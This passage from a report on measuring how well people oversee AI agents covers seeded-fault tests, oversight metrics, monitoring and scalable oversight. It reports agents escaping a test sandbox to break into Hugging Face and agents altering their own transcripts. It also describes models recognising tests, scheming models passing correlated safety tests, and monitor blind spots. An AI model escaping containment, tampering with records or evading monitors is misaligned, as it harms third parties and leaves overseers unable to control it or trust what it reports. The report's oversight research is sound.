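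To better separate reviewers' ability to notice problems from their willingness to object, a company can ask them to rate their suspicion from 1 to 5 before they decide. If a reviewer gives a faulty change a 5 and then approves it, they noticed the problem, and their manager should ask what kept them from objecting.

An organization can test reviewers under two conditions. In an announced test, reviewers know that some changes are faulty and have plenty of time, so the result approximates their capacity. In an unannounced test, the faults appear during ordinary work, so the result approximates the oversight they achieve. A team that catches 80% of faults in announced tests and 40% in unannounced ones has plenty of unused capacity. The gap suggests that more training won't help much, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were overloaded, distracted or indifferent.

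Small tests give imprecise results. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 faults has a hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. A perfect score is a separate problem, because z(100%) is infinite. Testers usually correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, then adding 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of sound changes. They also have to make sure that the "sound" changes contain no faults, or a reviewer who finds a real one will be marked as raising a false alarm.

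### Seeded errors

Airports have tested security screeners with seeded errors since the late 1990s. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Once the screener has flagged the bag or let it pass, the software reveals that the threat was artificial, so staff don't search the bag for it. The airport can measure each screener's hit rate, and screeners get practice and immediate feedback.

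A software company could do something similar by adding a fault to an agent's change before a person reviews it. It would need to automatically block the change from merging if the reviewer approves it. It would also have to keep that approval out of the agent's training data, or the agent would be rewarded for the planted fault.

Good results on planted images don't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures had nothing to do with X-ray images, such as a pat-down that missed a fake bomb taped to an investigator's back.

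The nearest equivalent for AI development is what Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate test results, and records what share of these attempts its people and tools detect. This tests the whole chain of checks, including software that a reviewer never sees. Chan and colleagues classify it as a measure of capacity rather than of oversight achieved, because it is a controlled experiment. To avoid real damage, the company has to run the test in an isolated copy of its systems, which makes the test less realistic. The test also can't show whether an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

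### How many faults to plant

If a reviewer's true catch rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is *p*ⁿ. Suppose a reviewer catches 29 out of 29. Someone with a catch rate of 90% would manage that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%), so the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's rate is at least 90%. The general formula is

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*

A single miss raises the number considerably.

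| Catch rate to establish with 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A reviewer who gets one planted fault a week would need almost seven months to review 29 faults and nearly six years to review 299. A team of six could cover 299 in about a year by pooling its results, but one reviewer could be missing most faults even if the team's average looks good.

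Someone who catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so failing this test doesn't necessarily mean a reviewer is bad. The test sets a demanding standard for certifying reviewers, which makes it a poor way to identify weak ones. To decide who needs help, an employer should look at each reviewer's estimated catch rate and its margin of error.

These numbers also hold only if the planted faults are independent and resemble the real ones. If all 29 are variations on a missing comma, a reviewer who catches them all has shown little more than one who catches a single fault.

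### Realism and faults nobody thought to plant

Planted faults can be too easy to spot. If engineers write them in a hurry, the faults may not match the agent's usual style, and reviewers will learn to look for that difference instead of the problem itself. Faults taken from past incidents are more realistic, but long-serving staff may remember them. An AI system can write new ones in the agent's own style, but someone who knows the code then has to confirm that they are real faults. Several people should supply the faults, and the company should retire each one after a few uses.

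Planting faults also makes them more frequent. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers at a company that plants faults in one change out of ten may therefore be more alert than they would be without the test. That is good for safety while the planting lasts, but the measured catch rate won't apply to teams that work without it.

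No seeded test covers a type of fault that nobody has imagined. The agent that turned students away would have passed any test that planted faults in single refusals. A partial remedy is to have two people review the same work independently. Suppose Ruth finds 24 faults and Owen finds 15, of which 12 are the same. Owen has found half of the faults Ruth found, so he has probably found about half of all the faults. That puts the total at about 30 (24 × 15 / 12). Together they have found 27, so about three remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

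This method doesn't require planted faults, but it misses faults that neither reviewer can see. If 20 more faults lie in a part of the system that neither reviewer understands, the estimate will still be about 30. Adding a reviewer with a different background helps, and so does studying real incidents and asking who could have caught them.

### Performance without AI

Many reviewers now use AI tools to check AI output, so a good score on a seeded test may be largely due to the tool. That is fine as long as the tool works. An employer has to test reviewers without it to find out what they could do if it failed or shared the agent's blind spots.

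In the simplest design, each reviewer checks two sets of changes of similar difficulty, one with their usual tools and one without. If a team catches 85% of faults with the tools and 80% without, it can cope with an outage. If it catches only 30% without them, it relies on the tools to find most faults, and the company needs another way to find out when they stop working.

Repeating the test shows whether skill is declining, but only if the group is large enough. If one engineer catches 16 of 20 faults in January and 12 of 20 in July, the difference could easily be chance, but a drop from 160 of 200 to 120 of 200 across ten engineers almost certainly isn't. The second test needs new faults because people remember the old ones, and a few reviewers should try both versions beforehand to check that they are equally hard. The employer also has to track the same people, since a team's average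 can fall because its best reviewer has left.

Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks. If people mainly supervise the AI and the combination does better than the AI alone, their oversight is still improving the results. If they simply divide the work between them, a better joint result doesn't show whether oversight helped. Such trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare across years because the participants differ.

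People can find a fault in a system without understanding how the system works. An auditor can test their understanding directly by asking them to explain or predict what the system does. This is called a comprehension audit.

### Metrics for a whole company

Tests measure how well selected people handle selected faults. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research across a company. For oversight, they consider the most feasible starting points to be AI use in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and lists of AI permissions. Retrospectives on how effective oversight has been take the most effort.

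| Metric | What the company records | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw that contribution | Demand and oversight achieved |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on activities such as writing code, directing AI and reviewing its output | Oversight achieved |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people reviewed it | Oversight achieved, the gap and, indirectly, demand |
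| AI permission lists | What agents may do, and which actions need a person's approval | Demand |

None of these four metrics measures oversight capacity. A company that adopted only the easiest ones would learn how much its agents do and how long people spend checking them, but not whether those people would recognise a fault. Of the other ten metrics, Chan and colleagues link three to capacity: oversight red-teaming, the number and seniority of researchers, and staff surveys that ask how much AI tools help with oversight.

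For high-stakes decisions, the people involved would fill in a short survey as part of the sign-off. It might ask whether AI drafted the options, whether they adopted its recommendation with little change, and what oversight they exercised. Researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't record whether the decision was good.

Software could track *researchers' time* by having an AI system classify what is on their screens. Ten hours of review means more oversight than one hour, other things being equal. But the software can't distinguish hard thinking from staring at a page, and it misses work done away from the screen, such as when a researcher works out what is wrong on the way home.

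*Retrospectives* come closest to measuring the oversight gap. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, data analyses and records of training-run monitoring. It notes who reviewed each item and how, along with any defects, how serious they were and when they were found. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work probably needs more oversight than before.

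A company that gives its riskiest changes the closest review may find more defects among those than among changes that nobody read, even if the review works well. It could avoid this by randomly assigning light or close review to changes of similar low risk. Recent work will also look better than older work, because people have had less time to find its defects. A fairer comparison counts only the defects found within a fixed period after each change, such as 90 days.

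*Permission lists* take little extra work to produce, since a company has to decide anyway what its agents may do. A list might let agents edit test code freely but require one approval for production code and two for a large training run. Chan and colleagues caution that practice can differ from the written rules, because managers grant exceptions and approvals may be perfunctory. A longer list of permissions also may not mean more demand for oversight if the agents have become much more reliable.

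Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag behind events, so by the time a trend looks worrying, it may be late to intervene. The lag is longest for retrospectives, which depend on someone discovering a defect. Time records and decision surveys describe the present or the recent past. Permission lists can give early warning because companies grant permissions before agents use them. Skill tests can too, if people lose the ability to find faults some time before a serious one occurs.

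Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions and defects in its work become more common, the combination is more worrying than either trend alone.

### What Anthropic has published

Few companies have published comparable figures, and the most detailed come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined employment records, usage logs, surveys and interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

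Wilmers and colleagues use "meta-work" to mean managing agents rather than working on the task itself. An automatic classifier judged whether each of 2,000 sampled one-line summaries of chats with Claude concerned meta-work. The share that did rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

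The 22% figure is the share of Anthropic staff's chats that are meta-work, not the share of their time spent overseeing AI, and chats may be short or long. Meta-work includes reviewing agents' output and building tools to monitor them, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning agents' tasks and documenting how to work with them. The figure also leaves out employees who read an agent's code without chatting about it. The rise is good evidence that managing agents takes up more of people's interaction with Claude, but it doesn't reliably show how much checking they do.

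Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming they read 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

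Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of it is intermediate steps and routine messages. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on how much people need to read, not a measure of the oversight gap. It still shows that engineering staff could not follow a manager's instruction to "check everything". Marketing staff could, but it would take a lot of their time.

Sources also conflict on how much time agents spend waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, writes that 80% of *delays* in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. According to the Korean summary, waiting takes up about 80% of all session *time*. If a ten-hour session included one hour of delays, the agent would wait for 48 minutes on the first reading and eight hours on the second. Hochstein's remark that agents spend more time waiting than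 working fits the second reading better. On either reading, waiting shows that people's attention is scarce, but it doesn't measure how carefully they check an agent's work when they turn to it.

The study also compared code written by agents with code that the same person had written in the same month and part of the codebase. The two didn't differ in how often someone later deleted or reversed them. The comparison resembles one of Chan and colleagues' retrospectives, but it doesn't break the results down by level of review, so it can't show how much the reviewers contributed. Like He and colleagues' count of reverts, it includes only faults that someone noticed.

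In an earlier survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025), some worried about losing the skills they need to criticise code and supervise AI. Their concern is a reason to test those skills, but the survey didn't measure them.

Anthropic's figures describe one unusual company, and outsiders can't reproduce them from the published data. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, so they can verify its safety practices and its measures of oversight. Chan and colleagues favour such outside checks because a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it has automated.

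### Signs of careless review

Between tests, records of ordinary work can show where review may be weak. The most useful sign is probably how review time varies with the difficulty of the change. A careful reviewer will usually spend longer on 800 lines of new logic than on a corrected spelling mistake. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each is probably approving the large changes on trust.

Reading speed gives a rough minimum for how long a full review takes. A change with 3,000 words of code and comments takes 12 minutes to read once at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds hasn't read it all. That may be reasonable if most of it is generated test data. If the change decides how a company scores its models, someone should ask the reviewer why they approved it so quickly.

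Other signs include an approval rate that climbs through the afternoon, comments only about layout, and reviewers who never open the files a change affects. A company can also check whether reviewers object more often to risky changes than to routine ones. If they object to both equally often, they may not be telling the two apart.

Like the falling comment counts described earlier, these signs can have innocent explanations. An expert may quickly see what takes a newcomer hours, and a long review may include time the reviewer spent away from the work. The records may also be wrong. METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used typed messages to estimate how long seven staff members had spent working with Claude Code. When one agent starts another, the first agent's messages can look just like a person's, so such an analysis may count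 an agent's activity as human attention.

These signs are therefore better for choosing which teams to test than for judging individual reviewers. A team with many 40-second approvals might catch nearly all the planted faults, in which case its manager doesn't need to intervene.

### Surveillance and gaming

Measuring oversight capacity means monitoring people at work. Software that classifies what is on an engineer's screen will also record private messages, toilet breaks and slow days. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers might later use such data to judge staff. This risk is realistic, because a manager choosing whom to dismiss will find it hard to ignore a ranked list of catch rates. Staff who expect this may resist the tests or leave, and the company would then lose oversight capacity.

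A company can get most of the useful information without constant tracking. It can sample one week in each quarter, report review times for teams only, and delete the raw data soon afterwards. It can also have a separate group run the tests and show each reviewer's score only to that reviewer. But a manager who sees only the average can't help the one person who misses most faults. Airports accept individual testing because a single missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. There is a similar case for testing individuals who approve changes to a hospital's drug-dosing software, but a much weaker one for testing those who check marketing copy.

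Measures also become less useful once people have a reason to try to score well on them. If a company sets a minimum review time, reviewers can leave the window open while they do something else. If it rewards a high catch rate, they can object to everything. *d*′ is more robust to this than the catch rate, because a reviewer who objects at random to 95% of changes catches 95% of the faults but also rejects 95% of the sound work, which gives a *d*′ of 0. But reviewers can still raise their *d*′ by learning what planted faults look like, without getting any better at finding real ones.

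A company that pays bonuses for finding planted faults should measure performance with a separate set of planted faults, written by different people and with no reward attached. It should also check from time to time whether teams that score well on planted faults let fewer real faults through than teams that score badly. If they don't, the company should replace the test.

### A set of measures for one team

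Suppose eight engineers at an AI company review agent-written changes to the software that scores new models. They could use the following measures. The thresholds for action are illustrative, and the team would adjust them after a few months.

| Measure | How often | What it tracks | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of what agents may do without approval | Whenever it changes | Demand | Agents gain the power to change scoring rules unreviewed |
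| Review hours needed and available | Weekly | Demand and capacity | Need exceeds availability for two weeks |
| Announced test without AI: 20 faulty and 40 sound changes per engineer | Quarterly | Capacity | The team catches under 75% of faults, or *d*′ falls clearly |
| Planted faults in ordinary work, one per engineer per week | Continuously | Oversight achieved | The catch rate is 20 points below the announced test |
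| Review time compared with size and difficulty of change | Monthly, for the team | Possible skimming | Difficult changes take no longer than easy ones |
| Fresh review of 50 merged changes chosen at random | Quarterly | Oversight gap | Anyone finds a serious fault |
| Drill in which an engineer has to stop a running agent | Quarterly | Capacity | Stopping it takes more than five minutes |

The drill tests whether an engineer who finds a fault has the access and authority to act on it, which the other tests don't show.

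The announced test takes each engineer ten hours a quarter, at ten minutes a change. Reading the planted faults takes the team about 17 hours, and the fresh reviews take about 25, at half an hour each. Writing and checking the faults might take another 60. The total is roughly 180 of the team's 4,160 hours, or between 4% and 5%. That is a lot for a team whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Such a team could drop everything except the permission list and an occasional fresh review. The time is easier to justify for software that helps decide whether a model is safe to release.

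Suppose the engineers catch 82% of the faults in the announced test but only 45% of those planted in their ordinary work. With about 160 faults in the announced test and 104 in the quarter's work, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers can find the faults but miss most of them in ordinary work, so their manager should look at the workload, the release targets and what happens to people who object. If they catch 45% in both, they need training, or colleagues who know the scoring code better. If they catch 82% in both but the fresh review still finds serious faults, the planted faults don't represent the ones that get through, and the next test should include faults like those the review found.

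## How human capacity relates to monitoring AI behaviour

Tests of reviewers measure what people can do, but most measurements that AI companies publish concern what the AI does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can measure, for instance, how often a model lies about having finished a task, but not whether the engineer who gets that result will understand it or dare to stop the model.

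Measuring human capacity is easy to confuse with monitoring AI behaviour because monitoring supplies much of the information overseers use. A better monitor adds to human capacity only if people can judge its warnings and act on them.

### Good and poor monitoring, strong and weak capacity

Suppose a monitor flags a share *m* of an AI system's faults. The staff correctly judge and fix a share *h* of the flagged faults, and find and fix a share *u* of the others by themselves. The share of all faults that they fix is

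*mh* + (1 − *m*)*u*

In the table, which uses invented figures, a good monitor flags 95% of faults and a poor one flags 30%. Strong staff fix 90% of flagged faults and 30% of unflagged ones, while weak staff fix 40% and 5%.

| AI monitoring | Human capacity | Faults flagged | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 95% | 87% |
| Good | Weak | 95% | 38% |
| Poor | Strong | 30% | 48% |
| Poor | Weak | 30% | 16% |

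In this example, strong staff with a poor monitor fix more faults than weak staff with a good one. Other figures could reverse that result, but a company that looked only at its monitor's detection rate would always rate the cases in the top two rows as equally safe.

OpenAI's procedure since August 2026 aims to combine good monitoring with strong human capacity. Under the procedure, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These teams presumably know the systems, and they have the authority to stop them.

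Monitoring can work well even when human capacity is weak. For example, a hospital's monitor might correctly report that a dosing program has begun to ignore kidney test results, but the only person on duty is an IT contractor who doesn't know that failing kidneys change the safe dose and marks the alert as low priority. Similarly, the crew of Air France Flight 447 heard a stall warning but didn't recognise the stall.

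Monitoring was poor in a recent case at OpenAI, even though human capacity was apparently strong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task, but the monitor wasn't running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own estimate, made afterwards, that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, people who could have stopped the agents were available but weren't alerted.

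*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives AI-assisted targeting in armed conflict as an example of poor monitoring combined with weak human capacity. Officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how it classified people. They needed both a better monitor to produce warnings and enough time to read them.

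### Auditing, monitoring and investigating

*Loss of Oversight* (2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides the oversight of AI systems into three activities: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. The paper is mainly about the evidence that AI systems provide, but each activity also requires different things of people.

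Auditors have to anticipate failures that haven't happened yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, able to work on one problem for a long time, that failed during limited internal use in ways the pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, gave users more control and then restored limited access. Auditors also have to judge what a good test result means. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Experts disagree about how much anyone can learn from honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

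People who monitor a system in use need speed and the authority to act without calling a meeting. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond, so an agent could carry on for an hour. The rule that staff should pause when in doubt makes their job easier, since they don't have to prove that anything is wrong. But it also makes false alarms expensive, and staff who pause costly training runs several times for nothing may become more certain than they should be. Signs of trouble can also be spread across several parts of a system, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so the person who gets an alert may see only part of the problem.

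Investigators need time, access and a readiness to doubt the record. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done in July. According to Henry, they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and on the message board the agents had used. METR found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skilful ones it had missed. The investigators could not question the main model involved. The reports also don't describe anyone reading the model's internal activity, which Henry attributes partly to how new the tools for this are.

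AISI lists four places to look for evidence: a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes), its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other agents. An engineer can read messages and a chain of thought directly, at least in small amounts, but needs software to interpret the activations. If models do more of their reasoning internally, a company will need more people who can build and test such software, and its other engineers will be able to check less themselves.

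OpenAI has already taken a step in that direction. Fortune (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. In its own tests, OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well chain-of-thought monitoring works for the model, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Experts in the AISI interviews disagree about whether such designs will become dominant.

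AISI finds that current methods mostly work well on today's systems but depend on features of those systems that are likely to erode. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. It warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these features, and recommends that they start. Developers could also track their overseers' skills, since those can decline without anyone noticing too.

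### What OpenAI's monitors cover

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI was monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic in March 2026. The figure didn't cover the cybersecurity test from which agents broke into Hugging Face four months later, which shows that an accurate coverage rate can still exclude the activity that leads to an incident.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It then required monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all other tool use.

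OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers, followed by a human response. Probes read the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines what they pick up, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system.

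The August requirements appear to close the gap that mattered in July, which was in coverage, the share of activity that the monitors watch. But a monitor can watch everything and still miss faults, and the staff who respond depend on what four layers of software pass on to them.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, separate the claim that monitors cover every internal setting from the claims that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control and that they are trustworthy themselves. They want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test each claim. Someone could test the staff who answer the alerts in the same way, by sending them a realistic false alert and a realistic true one and seeing which they act on.

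### Whether AI overseers can replace people

AI overseers are fast and cheap to run, and they don't get bored. OpenAI's probes run on every token, or piece of text, that a monitored model produces. The company estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. By contrast, Anthropic's engineers couldn't read everything their agents write even if they did nothing else.

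*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues for AI overseers in government. Courts and senior officials can review only a small share of an agency's decisions. An AI auditor could in theory examine all of them, find officials who treat similar cases differently, notice gradual changes, and send unusual cases to a person. The paper accepts that such an auditor could introduce its own errors and biases.

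The best evidence for replacing people is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The automatic classifier did so much better than the human testers that a company would have gained very little by keeping both.

That result came from a type of fault that someone had already defined and could plant. It may not extend to every fault, partly because AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they watch. Monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns of a circular dependence when AI systems also help write the monitors, tests and logging software that will later oversee AI. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, though both developers may have trained their models on much of the same text. Human reviewers share blind spots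 too, especially if the same person trained them all.

Someone also has to judge the monitor. As with the insurer Birch, a second system can check the monitor, but eventually a person has to test one of the two on cases with known answers.

People also have to decide what counts as a fault. A monitor could have counted how many students the research group's agent was turning away, but the head of the group had to decide that turning students away was wrong. Once somebody has made that decision, software can apply it thousands of times, but people are needed again when a case comes up that the decision doesn't cover.

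AI can therefore take over most of the reading, and at some companies it already has. To take over all of it, AI would have to reliably catch faults nobody has described, and tests with planted faults can't show that it does.

### When the monitor and the person miss the same faults

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of faults, and a person who reads the same work misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1% (0.05 × 0.2). If the person sees only the monitor's summary, they can't find faults the summary leaves out, so 5% get through.

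Even the 5% assumes the person acts on every fault in the summary. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of those faults, the total rises to 24% (5% + 0.2 × 95%). The company would then have been safer letting the monitor stop the agent without asking anyone.

Most real arrangements fall between these cases. The person may read some of the original work, but the summary has already shaped what they look for. The number of faults that get through therefore depends on the share of the monitor's misses that the person also misses. If that share is 60% instead of 20%, 3% of faults get through, three times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

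Random checks are a slow way to measure that share. Suppose agents take a million actions, 200 of them faulty, and the monitor flags 190 of the faults along with 1% of the sound actions. That leaves about 990,000 unflagged actions, ten of them faulty. A reviewer's random sample of 1,000 of these has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. It would be quicker to collect faults that the monitor is known to miss, plant them in ordinary work, and count how many of them people find. One good reason to keep experienced engineers is that they can also guess where the monitor is likely to be weak and look there first.

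### Scalable oversight and human judges

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the method assumes it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. Each debater exposes the other's errors, so the judge has fewer left to find. Mathematical results show that an honest debater can win even against a much stronger opponent, but only under idealised conditions.

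Experiments with human judges are fairly encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while two language models that had the text argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as debaters on a similar task. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing both sides, and 74% after hearing a single advocate who defended the wrong answer half the time. A person who reads one monitor's summary is closer to the single-advocate case.

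The judges in both experiments could have understood the text but did not have access to it, and a debater could settle many points by quoting a passage. In a dispute about whether a safety experiment was well designed, debaters may have nothing so decisive to quote.

Human-AI complementarity means combining people and AI so that they do better together than either would alone. The meta-analyses described earlier found that this doesn't happen on average in decision tasks, but it can. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check facts in AI-written answers. Using the AI's confidence to decide whose rating to rely on was more accurate than relying on either alone. An AI assistant made the people more accurate still, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it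 displayed only search results and evidence. This is a good argument for monitors that show people the suspicious action before giving an opinion of it.

### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Fact-checking is fairly easy to supervise, because there is usually an answer to find. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, who are psychologists and AI researchers, name five bottlenecks that limit human supervision more generally. They argue that every stage of making AI systems behave well, from choosing training data to overseeing agents at work, relies on human judgement, and that the weaknesses of that judgement have been studied far too little.

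- *Biased and context-sensitive judgement.* The same reviewer may reach a different verdict after seeing the AI's answer first, or late in the day.
- *Plural and contested values.* Two careful people can disagree about whether a frozen pipe counts as an accident, and neither has made a mistake.
- *Limited attention and throughput.* People read slowly and tire.
- *Limited counterfactual reasoning.* To judge an agent's choice, an overseer often has to work out what would have happened if it had done something else, and people are poor at that.
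- *Expertise-limited verification.* Some work is beyond the people who have to check it.

AI tools help most with attention, since software can read everything and pass on a small part to people. They can help with counterfactuals by rerunning a task under different instructions, and with expertise by dividing a hard question into easier ones. They may reduce bias or add to it, depending on what they show and when. No amount of checking will settle contested values. An AI system can describe what each side wants, but people with some authority still have to choose between them.

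Voudouris and colleagues want research on how to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more work and harder work.

### Correlated errors in automated safety research

The hardest work to check may be research on whether AI is safe. Some AI companies hope that AI agents will do much of this research, with each generation of agents helping to establish that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could fail even if no agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). The agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor people notice.

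The argument begins with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task, unlike checking a proof, is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a much more capable model. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that mistakes in safety research won't always be corrected in time, because they may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

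Errors in AI-written research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that judges overlook, a problem related to the approval feedback loop. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might give a test file a name from which the model can work out that it is being tested. Agents produce more research than people can read closely, and some of their arguments may become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

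Correlation makes this worse when someone has to combine many results into one verdict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each test it. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten papers rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is still about 9%. It would stay at about 9% even if the model passed tests in another ninety papers based on the same assumption.

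These numbers are invented, but they show how a reviewer could check every paper, find nothing wrong, and still reach a far too confident verdict. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods of scalable oversight solve this problem. Dividing a question into parts still leaves some that need difficult judgement, and the methods have no satisfactory way of combining uncertain, related answers.

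The paper argues from plausible premises and reports no experiment on automated safety research. Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the aether, and the paper doesn't measure how much worse this problem is among AI agents. The tests it proposes would help to find out. In one, non-experts could use different kinds of AI help to judge work that an expert can assess reliably, and researchers could compare their verdicts with the expert's. In another, agents would condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those results, to test how much of the research they preserve.

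### When monitoring tools add to human capacity

A monitor saves people time by selecting what they read, but each false alarm takes up some of that time. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious fault, and a monitor flags 95% of the faults. Seven people judge the alerts, each working eight hours a day.

| Sound sessions flagged by mistake | Alerts a day | Hours needed at 30 minutes each | Time the team has for each alert |
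|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 110 | 55 | 31 minutes |
| 1% | about 1,010 | 505 | 3 minutes |

Both versions of the monitor detect the same faults. The version in the first row lets seven people watch 100,000 sessions, which they could not do without it. With the version in the second row, they have three minutes to make a decision that takes thirty, so they will probably dismiss alerts by habit. To answer the alerts properly, the company would need 63 people or a better monitor.

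If an alert includes the agent's actions and the relevant files, the person reviewing it can disagree with the monitor and may notice other problems. If it includes only a score and a one-line summary, they can do little except accept it. Reading this evidence takes longer for each alert, so the approach works only if there are few enough alerts for people to review them all.

Monitoring can also gradually reduce people's capacity to oversee AI. A company with a good monitor has a reason to move its best engineers to other work, or to stop training new ones to find faults unaided. The remaining staff then see and practise on mainly the cases the monitor selects. For a year or two the company may still be safer, because the monitor catches more faults than the staff ever did.

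The company can check whether its staff are getting worse at finding faults by regularly testing them without the monitor's alerts, on sessions that include faults the monitor missed. If the staff find fewer faults each quarter while the monitor's detection rate stays the same, they should spend some of the time the monitor saves practising without it.

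## What laws and audits ask of overseers

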